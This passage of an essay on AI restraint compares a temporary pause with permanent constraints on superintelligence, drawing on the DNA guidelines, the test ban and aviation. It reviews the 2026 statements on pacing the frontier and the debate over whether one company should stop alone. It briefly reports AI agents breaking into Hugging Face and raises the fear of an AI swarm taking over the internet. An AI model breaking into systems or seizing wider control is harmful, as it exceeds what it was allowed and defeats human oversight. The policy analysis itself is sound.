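Dropping a constraint also doesn't always make a loss of control more likely. Moonshot could have left the cyberattack material in its model's training with little added risk to itself, since most of the danger falls on the people its users might attack. And if an AI already has goals its owner would accept, the owner may be able to stop approving each of its decisions and lose very little control. The assurance game therefore gives rivals no reason to accept constraints that mainly protect other people, or that they think their own systems don't need.

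### A pause or a permanent constraint?

Restraint can mean delaying superintelligence for a few years while researchers learn how to make it safe. It can also mean building a superintelligence and keeping it constrained for as long as it exists, even if some of its rivals are not.

The precedents support a pause much better than a permanent constraint. A pause constrains companies and governments, much like those that accepted the test ban and the DNA guidelines. The supply of advanced chips is concentrated enough to make the largest projects visible. And the constraint doesn't yet have to hold against a mind that is better than any human at evading it.

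The geneticists' pause of 1974–75 is the closest match because they used the time to work out how to contain their experiments and then resumed most of them, but they gave up much less than AI companies would. A pause needs to last only as long as the safety work. The inspectors in the earlier example, who had only a 36% chance of catching every forbidden project for fifty years, would have a 96% chance during a two-year pause.

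Aviation is the best precedent for a permanent constraint, but certification applies to every competitor, and passengers want it. Once the pause was over, the constraints on a superintelligence might not apply to its competitors, and its users might not want them. The pause would have helped the constrained system if researchers had used the time to find constraints that reduce capability only slightly, or if governments had used it to agree on rules for everybody.

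Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that we should be able to slow down because safety research takes time, and people may not be ready for each stage of AI development if it comes too soon after the last. He thinks opponents of restraint who accept that this lack of readiness could kill everyone are in effect planning to die in those scenarios. He especially favors "building the brakes", which means giving people the option to slow down if they get stronger evidence of danger.

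He is less sure how well restraint would work in practice. One difficulty is that governments can monitor chips much more easily than research into better algorithms. If 1% of the world's computing power escaped a pause and algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, then after about two and a half years that 1% could do as much as all the world's computing power could at the start. A pause that also slowed research would last longer, but it is hard to say how much longer.

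Forbidding all further progress, which Carlsmith calls red-lighting, is also simpler than running a system that approves new steps once they are safe, which he calls green-lighting. Countries might have to share their algorithms to judge whether a step was safe. The National Institutes of Health did something like green-lighting when it issued its DNA guidelines, but it funded much of the research, and the experiments it judged were not military secrets.

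Carlsmith also worries that international restraint could concentrate power by putting AI development in fewer hands, or help authoritarian governments gain ground. Progress might build up during a pause and then arrive all at once. He still thinks people should try hard to make restraint possible.

Some people fear that a pause would never end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on a huge flow of investment that would be hard to restart after a pause. On this view, never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of an extremely long pause, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She considers stopping too little far more dangerous than stopping too much.

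The precedents give each side some support. Geneticists resumed work within months. American reactor building slowed for decades, although the country never banned it and still wanted electricity. AI is probably closer to genetics in how badly people would want it back, but closer to nuclear power in how much money it needs. A delay of a few decades would be a serious loss to people who might have benefited from the technology, but later generations could still build it, whereas they couldn't undo an extinction.

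### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon automate AI research and improve faster than anybody could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

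People in an assurance game would say that they are willing to stop if everyone else does, but people in a prisoner's dilemma might sincerely say the same. The difference shows only when a rival stops and the others have a chance to take advantage of it.

Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but didn't propose that they halt training. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

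His plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

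The heads of rival companies endorsed the essay within hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that slowing down would let less careful adversaries catch up. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know the call to slow down was a bid to control regulation or an election-season stunt.

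ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit, and resistance from President Trump. The companies could have slowed down at any time, but much of their progress had come from competing with each other. Anthropic and OpenAI were also heading for enormous stock market listings, although OpenAI had postponed its own to work on safety. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggested judging AI companies like airlines, by whether they avoid crashes. But airlines already compete under rules that bind them all, while AI companies would first have to agree on such rules.

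Amodei thought the easiest international agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter an attack.

The comparison with missile treaties is imperfect because the advantage from breaking a limit on the pace of AI development grows over time. A country that secretly builds 10% more missiles than a treaty allows gains little, because it still can't escape retaliation. But if two countries start level and agree to double their AI capability no more than once a year, and one secretly doubles it every six months, the cheater will have four times the other's capability after two years.

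China also limits how much time the American companies can gain by themselves. Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. In November he estimated that the American lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. So democracies acting alone could gain at most one year of the year or two he wanted, and only by using up their whole lead. The recent talks between Trump and Xi haven't yet produced a limit on development that would give them more time.

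In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The same problem arose with the test ban, which the superpowers accepted when they were far ahead. A leader may propose a good limit, but its rivals still have reason to ask whether the limit is meant to keep them behind.

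Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he announced that Anthropic had slowed down somewhat on its own. According to StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company delayed starting to train its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei considers this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

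The delay may have disadvantaged Anthropic without slowing dangerous AI by much. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so researchers can make up much of the lost progress later. Amodei also suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve future ones. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which Lifland thinks would delay full automation by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it as AI research sped up.

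Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will require many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Anthropic has so far taken much smaller steps. Downs and colleagues would expect this, since competitors tend to choose restraints they can bear.

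### Should one company stop alone?

The most heated argument about restraint this autumn was over what a careful company should do if its rivals won't stop. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, supports a mutual pause. His earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks critics who respond to proposals for a mutual pause as if they were for a unilateral one. But his post "Against SURA" attacks the idea of a unilateral pause. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for the view that safety-minded companies, employees and countries should stop even if they expect the race to continue without them.

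Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's argument before disputing it. Alexander thinks people should try for a global pause but that it will probably fail, so much of the hope for survival lies in other plans. He argues that if the most careful companies stop and their most careful employees quit, those plans will be left to people who care less about safety.

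In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes Plan C, in which the careful companies race ahead and build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerous, they agree among themselves to pause. They use their lead to make one system safe and release it just before the less careful companies catch up.

Decker (2026) takes Alexander's side in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. He argues that companies can take expensive precautions only while they are ahead, and that if the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The experiment in which people who were behind chose unsafe development more often is evidence against this, since a larger lead may make the followers more reckless.

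Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company stop its research on new capabilities and move the staff to alignment and products. The company would define the pause itself, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with its rivals. If they didn't follow, it would resume the research.

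An example shows how much being able to resume after a pause matters. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the news of Anthropic's delay, imagines a company that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Suppose a mutual pause would raise the chance to 95%. If the company stops for good, it needs to be at least 57% sure that its rivals will follow. But if it can resume after a failed pause, and losing a few months lowers its 80% chance only to 78%, it needs to be about 12% sure.

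A longer pause would give rivals more time to follow, but it would also hurt the company more if they didn't. The company also might not be able to tell whether they had followed. Irving says a promise to pause only if others do is harder to get than Alexander assumes, because companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do. His own plan has some of the same difficulty, because the company would eventually have to decide whether its rivals were pausing or keeping quiet about their progress.

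Buterin's more basic objection to Plan C is that each side can tell itself that AI is dangerous, that it is the responsible one, and that it should therefore go faster than the others. If four companies each give themselves an 80% chance of developing AI safely and each of their rivals 60%, at least three of them are wrong about being the safest. If a company is no safer than its rivals, the world gains nothing from its winning, so even a small chance that the others would stop if it did is a reason for it to stop.

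*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts some risk that those companies will fail to agree. That risk may be considerable, because Plan C leaves the agreement until the prize is closest, when a company would gain the most by breaking it.

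Mowshowitz says Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause would probably fail, but he expects reasonable forms of stopping to help even if the race continues. Some evidence suggests that raising the alarm helps. The Associated Press reports that the industry leaders reached their agreement in September after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about AI's threat to humanity, though the Hugging Face break-in and political pressure may have mattered more. There is less evidence about whether rivals would follow a company that stopped. Anthropic's six-week delay is a poor test because the company kept doing research and its stated reasons for waiting were unrelated to whether anyone else stopped.
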